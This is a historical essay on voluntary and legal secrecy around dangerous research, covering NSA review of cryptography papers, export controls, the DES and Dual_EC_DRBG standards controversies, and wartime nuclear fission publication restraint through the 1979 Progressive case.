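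Davida also questioned whether such controls were legal. In 1978, the Justice Department had advised the White House that export rules were unconstitutional if they stopped private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. The department thought a prepublication review requirement might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards. In September 1980, the group's public members were discussing that question, but the government had still not given them the department's opinion.

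The NSF's advisers also criticised the proposed review, calling it "unnecessary, unprecedented, and likely to cause damage" to American scientists' ability and willingness to stay at the forefront of the field. Professional societies cooperated cautiously. The American Mathematical Society publicised the NSA's invitation without endorsing it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, encouraged authors to submit papers but did not check whether they had.

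### What the reviewers flagged

By 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers. Wallerstein reported that it saw national security problems in only two (about 4%), and that everyone involved was satisfied with how those were resolved. Landau, writing about two years after the group's recommendations, counted 35 papers, with "minor changes" suggested in two (about 6%). In 1989, an agency spokeswoman said that the NSA approved about 93% of papers.

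These figures suggest that false alarms were fairly rare among the papers authors submitted. Even if every flagged paper was harmless, the NSA wrongly flagged only about one in 15 to 25. The figures are much weaker evidence of how many harmful papers the review missed, because nobody outside the agency could check its judgement of the papers it approved, and an author who expected trouble could choose not to submit a paper.

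The NSA told the 1982 panel it was worried that it might miss a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough, which could then do serious damage. It thought this would become more likely as more researchers joined the field. It also disliked authors submitting papers to journals and to the agency at the same time, because a journal's referees could read a dangerous paper before the NSA had objected.

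A published breakthrough could do lasting harm by shortening the working life of code equipment, which governments take years to replace. The NSA was designing systems to remain in use until 2030, and some machines in service dated from soon after the Second World War. But the greatest breakthroughs of the period came before voluntary review began. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, MIT received 7,000 requests for the technical report. Voluntary review could have stopped the report's release only if RSA's three inventors had submitted it and agreed to hold it back.

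A 1989 dispute showed that asking for a paper to be withheld could achieve little once copies were circulating. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written a paper on fast encryption that did not require expensive equipment. Xerox showed it to the government while seeking an export licence for a computer program. Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that, according to Xerox executives, the NSA told them it would prefer the paper not to be published. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper.

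Merkle had already given copies to several colleagues for comment. One of them passed the paper to John Gilmore, a computer consultant who opposed the NSA's request, and Gilmore sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. He faced no criminal charges, and Xerox did not sue him. For anyone who thinks the paper was dangerous, this is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because the person most eager to publish decided for everyone.

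Gilmore said he had heard from officials close to Xerox that the company delayed the paper to protect its business with the agency. Xerox's vice president for research denied this and called it an ordinary business decision. If Gilmore was right, a company with government contracts was less free to refuse review than a professor was. And if the NSA had no record of its request, some of its objections may be missing from its 93% approval rate.

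### How the scheme ended

The two-year trial lasted much longer than planned. ACM (1994) found it still running and reported that the NSA had made few requests. Some authors had agreed not to publish when the agency asked, and others had made minor changes. The NSA had also apparently helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application involving Shamir, who thanked the agency publicly.

According to Corrigan-Gibbs, Inman recalled decades later that the process had worked for about ten years and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. The two accounts are compatible if authors gradually stopped sending papers while the NSA's invitation remained open.

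Wallerstein had already noted that anyone copying the scheme would have to consider that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers and a government agency expert in the field. Most of the researchers worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year, few of which caused the NSA any problem. He thought officials would find it much harder in other fields to judge what a single paper meant for national security. According to Inman, cryptography itself had stopped being such a small field within about a decade.

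### Export controls, Bernstein and Clipper

Researchers could ignore the NSA's advice under the voluntary scheme, but they still had to obey export law. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explained that the rules covered technical data as well as equipment. Officials had used the rules to restrict academic work even at open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might be in the audience.

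Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged these rules in court. He had designed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code, the human-readable text of the program. The State Department told him he would need a licence to export either one. Unlike the former officials in *Edgar v. Haines*, he had never signed a secrecy agreement.

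Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal district court ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit appeals panel sided with him two to one in *Bernstein v. United States*. The majority objected that officials had no clear criteria for refusing a licence and no firm deadline for deciding appeals, and that applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal.

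The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the decision so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. It had already moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more general export controls in 1996. In January 2000, it allowed people to post publicly available encryption source code online if they notified the government, and it made commercial encryption products easier to export. Bernstein got much of what he wanted, but the case left no binding appeals-court ruling on whether the government can require a licence to publish code.

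The Clinton administration tried to spread encryption that the government could unlock. In April 1993, it proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones and other communications equipment. The chip's algorithm was secret, and critics already suspected the NSA of having weakened DES, the 1977 federal encryption standard.

ACM described how a Clipper call would work. The two telephones agreed on a temporary key for the call. Each chip encrypted this key with its own permanent key and sent the result, along with its identification number, in a "law enforcement access field". Two government bodies each held half of every chip's permanent key. Investigators with legal authority to tap the call could obtain both halves, recover the temporary key and decrypt the conversation.

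Public comments were overwhelmingly negative, but the Commerce Department approved Clipper as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. A few months later, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed how users could evade the wiretap feature. The receiving chip tested whether an access field was genuine with a 16-bit checksum, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A computer could try random fields until one worked, and the caller could then use Clipper's encryption without giving investigators a usable key.

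In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) cites this flaw as evidence against the limits on AI cryptography research that the NSA was reportedly considering in December 2026. He notes that the administration eventually abandoned Clipper. Blaze's attack threatened wiretaps more than callers' privacy, and public opposition had started well before he published it. Still, little more than a year after Clipper was announced, an outsider found a serious fault in a system that NSA experts had designed in secret.

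### The effect on progress

Public cryptography grew despite the restrictions. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981), in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department, counted dozens of scientific papers in the previous five years and more than two dozen companies selling encryption equipment. They still expected existing policy to discourage researchers from exploring ideas related to cryptography and to reduce American companies' technical lead. They had consulted more than 60 experts, but this was a forecast, and they had no unrestricted field for comparison.

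Landau made a rough comparison between cryptology and other areas of theoretical computer science. About two years into the trial, the number of proposals to the NSF had risen by 10% in both. If review had driven many people away, cryptology would probably have grown more slowly than neighbouring fields. But cryptology had just had its most exciting discoveries in decades, so without the dispute it might have grown faster than its neighbours. Landau thought it was too early to tell.

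By 1994, ACM was confident that there had been "no long-term chilling effects" on the research community. Five years earlier, Davida had told Markoff that the NSA had "bullied the academic community", though he had personal reasons to resent the agency. ACM's conclusion also has a weakness, since the cryptographers whose experience it described would not have included people who chose another subject in 1980 because of the Meyer letter or the secrecy orders. The record shows that a field can grow quickly under light, voluntary review, but not how much faster it would have grown without it.

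Companies may have suffered more than academics, because they could not legally export an encryption device without a licence, while a professor could publish a paper over the NSA's objection. Davida complained in 1989 that the United States led the world in cryptographic research but had no products, though this was an exaggeration given the companies that Walling and colleagues had counted eight years earlier.

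The harm also seems to have been smaller than the NSA feared. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users adopted the new methods more slowly than he had predicted, so the agency lost less intelligence. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. He had also come to worry more about weak security at home, citing the theft of parts of the design for the F-35 fighter jet. He said that if he faced the same choice again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available to protect companies as well as the government.

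This is a striking statement from the man who had pressed for the controls and knew far more than his critics about what the NSA could read. But slow adoption abroad does not prove the controls were unnecessary, because export licensing made American encryption harder for foreigners to buy and may have caused some of the delay.

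## How NSA involvement affected trust in encryption standards

The NSA has also helped to write the encryption standards that banks, companies and other government agencies use. It has reason to want those standards strong for its defensive work and weak for its interception work. Outsiders have learned enough to see the influence of both interests in two standards: the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977 and Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that became a standard in 2006.

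### The unexplained tables in DES

The National Bureau of Standards, later renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for encryption algorithms in 1973 and 1974 and chose one from IBM, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. In each round, eight substitution tables (S-boxes) each replace six bits with four. Without these tables, simple algebra would break the cipher, so a hidden pattern in them could have given the NSA a secret way to break it.

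IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them. At a government workshop in September 1976, the designer said that some of IBM's criteria happened to match classified ones, and that IBM had agreed not to reveal them. According to Branstad, Gait and Katzke's *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (1977), one participant found no weakness in the tables but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a trapdoor. Most participants accepted IBM's explanation, and the consensus was to adopt DES.

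Critics also thought the key was too short. An attacker can always try every key, and each bit removed from the key halves the work. Workshop participants estimated that a machine to try every key would cost between $20 million and $200 million. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables, but had not tampered with the design. The full Senate study was classified, so the critics had to take these conclusions on trust too.

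They learned the reason for the tables only after two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis around 1990. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The machine combines both messages in a pair with the same key bits, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares the two inputs to a table. Some input differences lead to particular output differences unusually often. By following the most likely differences through the rounds, the attacker can work out bits of the key.

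Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. He had helped design the DES tables to resist it. For any given input difference, a table has 32 possible pairs of inputs, and the designers allowed no more than eight of them to produce the same output difference. Biham and Shamir's differential attack on DES therefore needed more than 100 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

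IBM kept its criteria secret after talks with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but outsiders can check the tables against his criteria, and Biham and Shamir independently rediscovered the attack after it had been secret for about 15 years. The secrecy also hurt other designers, such as those of the Japanese cipher FEAL, which researchers later broke with the same kind of attack.

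The short key in DES is harder to defend than the changes to its tables. Seven outside experts contributed to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. One of them, Edward Felten of Princeton, knew of no technical reason for cutting the key from 64 bits to 56, since the longer version would have run just as fast. The cut made it 256 times easier to try every key. Another of the experts, Steven Lipner of Microsoft, compared DES with Lucifer, the 128-bit IBM cipher it came from, and noted that a shorter key was easier to build into the chips of the 1970s. He also said that Lucifer's original tables made it weaker than DES against anyone who knew about differential cryptanalysis. The DES tables were therefore better than critics had feared.

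### The two points in Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs secret numbers that nobody can guess. It usually starts with a little physical randomness, which a generator expands into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can compute the numbers that follow.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number means repeatedly adding it to itself, using a rule for adding points on the curve. This is easy to do, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the number from the starting point and the result. The generator's state is a number, s. The generator computes sQ, drops 16 bits from the x-coordinate and outputs the rest. It then computes sP, whose x-coordinate becomes the next state.

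Whoever chooses the points can pick a secret number d and arrange that P = dQ. That person can then predict the generator's output:

1. Take one block of output and try all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits, which gives a list of candidates for sQ.
2. Multiply each candidate by d. For the right one, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next state.
3. Discard the candidates that do not match the next few bytes of output, then compute everything that follows.

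A secure website sends some random numbers openly at the start of a connection and uses others to make secret keys. An eavesdropper who knows d can work out the secret numbers from the open ones.

Nobody outside the agency is known to have the real d, so researchers tested the attack by substituting their own points. Microsoft cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson found in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* that 32 bytes of output were enough for the attack to work in every experiment. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) described attacks on real encryption software. With 16 processors, these took about two seconds against one RSA Security library and about three hours in the hardest case against Microsoft's software.

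### The warnings and the withdrawal

The NSA designed the generator and supplied both points. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who was working on the draft standard, where Q had come from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. A different procedure for generating Q would have made a back door much harder to build, but Johnson said the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

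Members of the drafting committee learned in 2005 that a back door was possible, but it "didn't seem like a real threat", Kelsey recalled in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*. The NSA said it had generated the points in a secure, classified way, and the Defense Department was already using the algorithm. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time and deferred to the NSA. NIST let companies generate their own points, but a product needed the NSA's points to pass government certification, and Kelsey knew of no company that used its own.

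Researchers also showed in 2006 that the generator's output was slightly biased. Discarding more bits would have fixed this and closed the back door as well. According to Felten, the NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

At a conference in August 2007, Shumow and Ferguson warned that Dual_EC_DRBG could have a back door. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting one and did not know whether the designer had the secret number needed to use it. A few months later, Schneier's *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* brought the warning to a wider audience. NIST kept the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the number. NIST staff later admitted that instead of asking whether they thought the algorithm had a trapdoor, they should have asked whether a standard ought to include any algorithm that could have one.

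In September 2013, newspapers reported that a classified document leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". *The New York Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator. More than 50 certified products included it, and RSA Security's widely sold software library used it by default. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made it the default. The company denied ever intending to weaken its products. NIST dropped the generator from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015.

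The evidence for a deliberate back door is strong but circumstantial. Felten thought it highly likely, and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA and another of the seven experts, thought it almost certain. Lipner saw no clear signs of a deliberate attempt in NIST's account of how it developed the standard. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the NSA paying a company to make the generator the default. In 2015 another former NSA official, Michael Wertheimer, called it "regrettable" that the agency had not dropped its support after the 2007 warning, as quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's 'Apology' For Backdooring Crypto Standard Really A 'Sorry We Got Caught'*. But according to the blog post *More on the AMS and NSA* (2015),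 he never denied that the NSA had created a back door.

Felten argued that the suspected back doors in NIST's standards also made users less safe from criminals and foreign spies, in reply to those who would defend a back door that only the NSA could open. An incident at Juniper, a maker of network equipment, supports him. In 2015, the company found that an intruder had altered its firewall software, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with a different value of the constant Q from the NSA's. The intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another, so anyone who knew the matching secret number could probably decrypt some customers' traffic. This did not require the NSA's secret, because the algorithm lets whoever chooses Q know a matching secret number.

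### How one deception discounts honest advice

The DES and Dual_EC_DRBG cases looked much alike to people outside the NSA. Both standards contained numbers that nobody would explain, and the NSA's reasons for secrecy were also secret. The people who distrusted the DES tables were mistaken, as were the NIST staff who trusted the points in Dual_EC_DRBG.

An exposed deception can damage later cooperation, as a calculation with invented numbers again shows. Suppose that following honest but unexplained advice improves a standard by B, and that accepting a hidden weakness does ten times as much harm. If q is the chance that the advice hides a weakness, following it is worthwhile only if (1 − q)B > 10qB, or q is below about 9%. An engineer who raises q from 5% to 20% after a scandal should therefore stop following unexplained advice, even though, by that estimate, 80% of it is still honest.

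The NSA could have avoided suspicion over Dual_EC_DRBG by choosing the points through a public random procedure. Avoiding suspicion would have been harder with DES, because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack they were designed to resist. An agency that keeps a secret to protect users therefore sometimes cannot prove its honesty until someone else rediscovers the secret.

After 2013, doubt spread to standards with no known fault. The NSA had also chosen the starting values for 15 elliptic curves that NIST recommended for digital signatures. If the agency knew of a rare weakness that nobody else had discovered, it could have tried many values until it found a vulnerable curve. Felten had no evidence that the NSA had done this, and Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer among the seven experts, said most specialists believed the curves had no back door. Felten still advised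 NIST to generate new ones in public. NIST kept its main curves and added others from outside designers, including one by Bernstein.

A later dispute concerned Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices that the NSA published in 2013 and proposed as international standards. Delegates from several countries, including American allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, resisted the proposal, and some cited the Snowden documents. The NSA offered to drop the weaker versions, but the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) abandoned the proposal in 2018. Nobody had found a back door in either cipher. Distrust was one reason for the decision, but critics also complained that the NSA had explained its design choices poorly. A separate ISO standard for radio tags did adopt both ciphers.

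Distrust began before Snowden's disclosures. Lipner traced it back almost forty years, to DES. But Preneel thought that confidence in NIST had grown in the 15 years before the review, because NIST had chosen two major standards through open competitions.

The NSA's defenders can fairly say that the agency sometimes helped. Felten credited it with improving the DES tables, although the Senate committee called that help indirect and Coppersmith gave most of the credit to IBM's team. The NSA also corrected a flaw in a hash algorithm it had designed (a method of making short fingerprints of data), but never published its reasons for the change. Even after Dual_EC_DRBG, Lipner thought NIST would be shortsighted not to use the NSA's expertise, provided that NIST had enough experts of its own to know when to reject the advice.

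### NIST's reforms

American law still requires NIST to consult the NSA. Under a 1989 agreement, each agency chose half of a working group that reviewed NIST's security techniques before publication. Disagreements could go as far as the President, and NIST could not act until they were resolved. A 2010 version kept the joint review but dropped the dispute procedure.

The NSA's secrecy also affected the 2014 outside review. NIST told the experts that the NSA was still checking the two agencies' correspondence before release. Preneel had to write his report without the source documents, so he could not tell whether anyone had pressured NIST's staff. NIST also admitted that it had sometimes omitted the names of NSA contributors from its standards because clearance through the NSA's prepublication review took too long.

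The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, use open competitions and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. NIST (2015) replied that it would publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. NIST put another $6 million into cryptographic work, began revising its agreement with the NSA and set up an appeals process for people who thought NIST had broken its own procedures.

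In 2016, NIST opened a competition for post-quantum encryption, which should resist attack by future quantum computers. It accepted 69 candidates, invited anyone to try to break them and published the first three standards in 2024. A candidate called SIKE survived several rounds before two outside researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. Open review can miss a serious flaw for years, but in this case it allowed outsiders to find the flaw before NIST made SIKE a standard. The competition did not end suspicion of the NSA, and in 2022 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued NIST for records of the NSA's involvement.

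## Nuclear physics, from voluntary silence to secrecy by law

Nuclear physicists tried to censor themselves about forty years before cryptographers did, at first without government backing. They wanted to withhold research on fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. Researchers in Germany had discovered it in December 1938. If each split nucleus released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb.

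### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. As Weart recounted in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935, he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and suspected that he wanted to make money from it.

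In January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen. In early February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable proposing a halt to publication. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and did not mention secrecy. No cable had arrived by March, when Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

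The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French result appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, and a sustained chain reaction depended on that number.

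On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr agreed to it despite his doubts, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. The plan mainly lacked French agreement.

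Joliot answered that the proposal was reasonable but too late, since the American press had already reported neutrons from uranium. Szilard cabled back that the report concerned a different, harmless effect, but Joliot replied that he would publish. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If rivals published first, the team might lose funding for its work on nuclear power. They also expected the manuscripts to leak and thought a bomb was many years away.

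Joliot's group in France published its paper on 22 April 1939, estimating three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart found that the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, three of them wrote to government ministries about uranium. Joliot had in effect decided for everyone, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But the paper also prompted George Thomson to warn the government of Britain, one of Germany's future enemies.

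### Breit's committee

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but American journals kept publishing on it. Szilard began with his own work. In February 1940, he sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the journal to delay printing it. Szilard (1940) explained in his covering letter that the government had shown some interest in the subject for national defence. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. Szilard recognised that withholding work hurt young physicists more than established ones, and suggested a special fund to compensate them. The government's uranium committee did almost nothing, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

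Self-censorship works only if authors recognise the danger in their own results. In May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that ordinary uranium would turn into a new fissionable element inside a reactor. That element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the same process without seeing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication.

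Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then found a way to catch such papers. He chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publishing them. The members read these by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Weart dated Breit's proposal to about June 1940, but Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), put it in April. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission without any government official taking part.

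Breit had several advantages over Szilard. He had an official position and the cooperation of the editors, through whom nearly every paper had to pass. European rivals had already stopped publishing, so American authors risked less by waiting. German troops were also overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

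In March 1946, the editor of the *Physical Review* listed 18 letters and articles that authors had voluntarily withheld during the war, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). The journal had received two of them, which reported the discovery of plutonium, in early 1941 and published them in April 1946. The discoverers still received credit after the delay of about five years, and McMillan and Glenn Seaborg shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

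The count of 18 papers understates how much research went unpublished, because many physicists had moved to secret projects and were not submitting papers. During the war, TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret.

### The graphite result

The best-known argument that this silence worked concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is much easier to obtain than the main alternative, heavy water. In spring 1940, Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request.

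In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg got a much less favourable result, and Germany later chose heavy water. Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020) also blames Bothe's error for Germany's dependence on Norwegian heavy water supplies, which Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted.

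Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and reached a different conclusion. They compared estimates of carbon's cross section, which expresses how likely a nucleus is to absorb a passing neutron:

| Estimate | Millibarns |
|---|---|
| Fermi and Anderson, April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5, give or take 1 |
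| Highest value at which a German theorist thought a reactor could work | 7.8 |
| American bomb project, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation | 3.15 |

Bothe's figure was too high partly because his graphite contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons more than 200,000 times as strongly as carbon. An earlier German test of graphite had found no boron. Bothe burned some of his graphite to measure the impurities in the ash, but much of the boron escaped during burning. Fermi's group was puzzled by the same effect that month.

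Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in April 1941. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. German industry had lost its supply of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, and was short of coke even for steel. The Americans found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and gave graphite production the highest wartime priority.

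If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's result, had it been published, that pure carbon could work, but they would still have lacked the material. Park and colleagues' explanation is better documented than the story of a single fatal mistake. Weart's view could still be partly right, because German physicists might have tried harder to get good graphite if they had known in 1940 that it was worth having.

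Secrecy also kept useful information from people on the same side. French physicists who had escaped to Britain favoured heavy water, and the British followed them, because neither group knew Fermi's result. The German army compartmentalised its research, giving researchers only the information they needed for their own tasks. Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found boron. Park and colleagues calculated that, with this finding and a better value for how carbon scatters neutrons, Bothe could have reached 5.0 millibarns, almost the same as the American figure.

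### What the Soviet Union learned anyway

A sudden halt in publication can reveal the research it is meant to hide. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he noticed that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that all three countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Breit's committee had allowed some harmless papers to be published, but too few to hide the gap from Flerov.

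The letter may have had little effect. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, and Soviet spies had already discovered more than Flerov could infer. A 1995 Carnegie Corporation of New York summary of the historian David Holloway's work describes how an agent in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit secret intelligence reports with raising the Kremlin's interest. Stalin restarted nuclear research in September 1942, but according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, he made it a top industrial priority only after the Americans bombed Hiroshima.

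Journal censorship could not stop Klaus Fuchs from spying for the Soviet Union. A physicist on the British team, he worked from 1944 at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and gave the Soviets key information about implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a runaway chain reaction begins. He also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which turned out to be wrong. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) reported that intelligence from the United States started Soviet interest in a hydrogen bomb but did not provide a workable design. Until early 1954, Soviet scientists kept trying to make a version of the failed American design work, although they had also developed a successful design of their own.

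### The Smyth Report and the Philadelphia book

Three days after bombing Nagasaki, the American government published Henry Smyth's technical history of the bomb project. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, described the release as planned, meant to satisfy physicists and journalists and to show the project's scientists what they could safely discuss. The report barely mentioned plutonium chemistry, and the only bomb design it included was the "obvious method" of firing one piece of nuclear material into another with a gun.

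That autumn, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania used the report and pre-war papers to work out the rest. They had worked on radar during the war and never had access to bomb secrets. They wanted to prove that secrecy was futile, and they compiled their seminar notes into a book. One chapter briefly described implosion, which was still secret. Their publisher's advisers were worried, and the scientists agreed to let the War Department see the manuscript.

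Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, saw that if officials told the authors exactly which sentences to cut, they would confirm that those sentences were correct. He advised the government to say only that the book did not describe the government's work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, insisted on removing the section on bomb design. An official claimed that the authors must have seen secret reports, since they knew the word "implosion". William Stephens, who led the group, replied that the word was in the dictionary.

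The authors removed the section, but their troubles continued after the new Atomic Energy Commission took over. The Federal Bureau of Investigation asked Stephens to list from memory everyone who had received one of the 30 or 40 copies already in circulation. The book came out in late 1948, more than two years after the authors submitted it, and attracted almost no attention. Groves had wanted potential enemies to work out implosion for themselves, but Fuchs had already told the Soviet Union about it. The government declassified implosion in 1951 so that prosecutors could use it in the spy trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

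### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called restricted data. It covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data the government had declassified. The maximum penalty for misusing such data was death. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* notes that Congress was continuing the bomb project's rigid wartime controls. The 1954 Act replaced the earlier law and remains in force with amendments. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page shows that the 1954 Act covers much the same subjects.

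People call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone produces it, without the official decision that ordinary classification requires. It stays restricted until officials act to release it. Unlike the rules for ordinary classification, the Atomic Energy Act also does not require the government to have had a role in producing the information. Read literally, it covers a bomb design that a physicist works out at home with no government money.

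Wellerstein stressed that the law was vague about private work. The Atomic Energy Commission mostly followed Bradbury's advice and made no comment, and few people tested the law's limits in the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1970s, several students, including John Aristotle Phillips of Princeton, designed nuclear weapons from published sources to show how easily others could do it, and all of them agreed to censor themselves.

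### The *Progressive* case

In 1979, Howard Morland, an antinuclear activist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, that claimed to explain the Teller–Ulam design, in which a fission bomb sets off a much larger hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy declared parts of the article restricted data. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the government offered to rewrite it without those parts, but the magazine refused. On 9 March, Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren, 1979), and later that month he issued a preliminary injunction.

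TIME's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quoted Warren's view that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech, while wrongly allowing publication could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The danger depended on how much the article would add to what a weapons programme could find out anyway. In statements collected in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, experts for the defence pointed out that the basic "secret" took up only eleven lines of the manuscript, and thought many competent scientists might well be able to derive it from public sources.

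The injunction also restricted debate about itself. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979) that he could not discuss the article's contents or confirm whether other published material matched them, so he struggled to explain what the case was about. A Milwaukee newspaper sent a reporter to public libraries to see what he could find.

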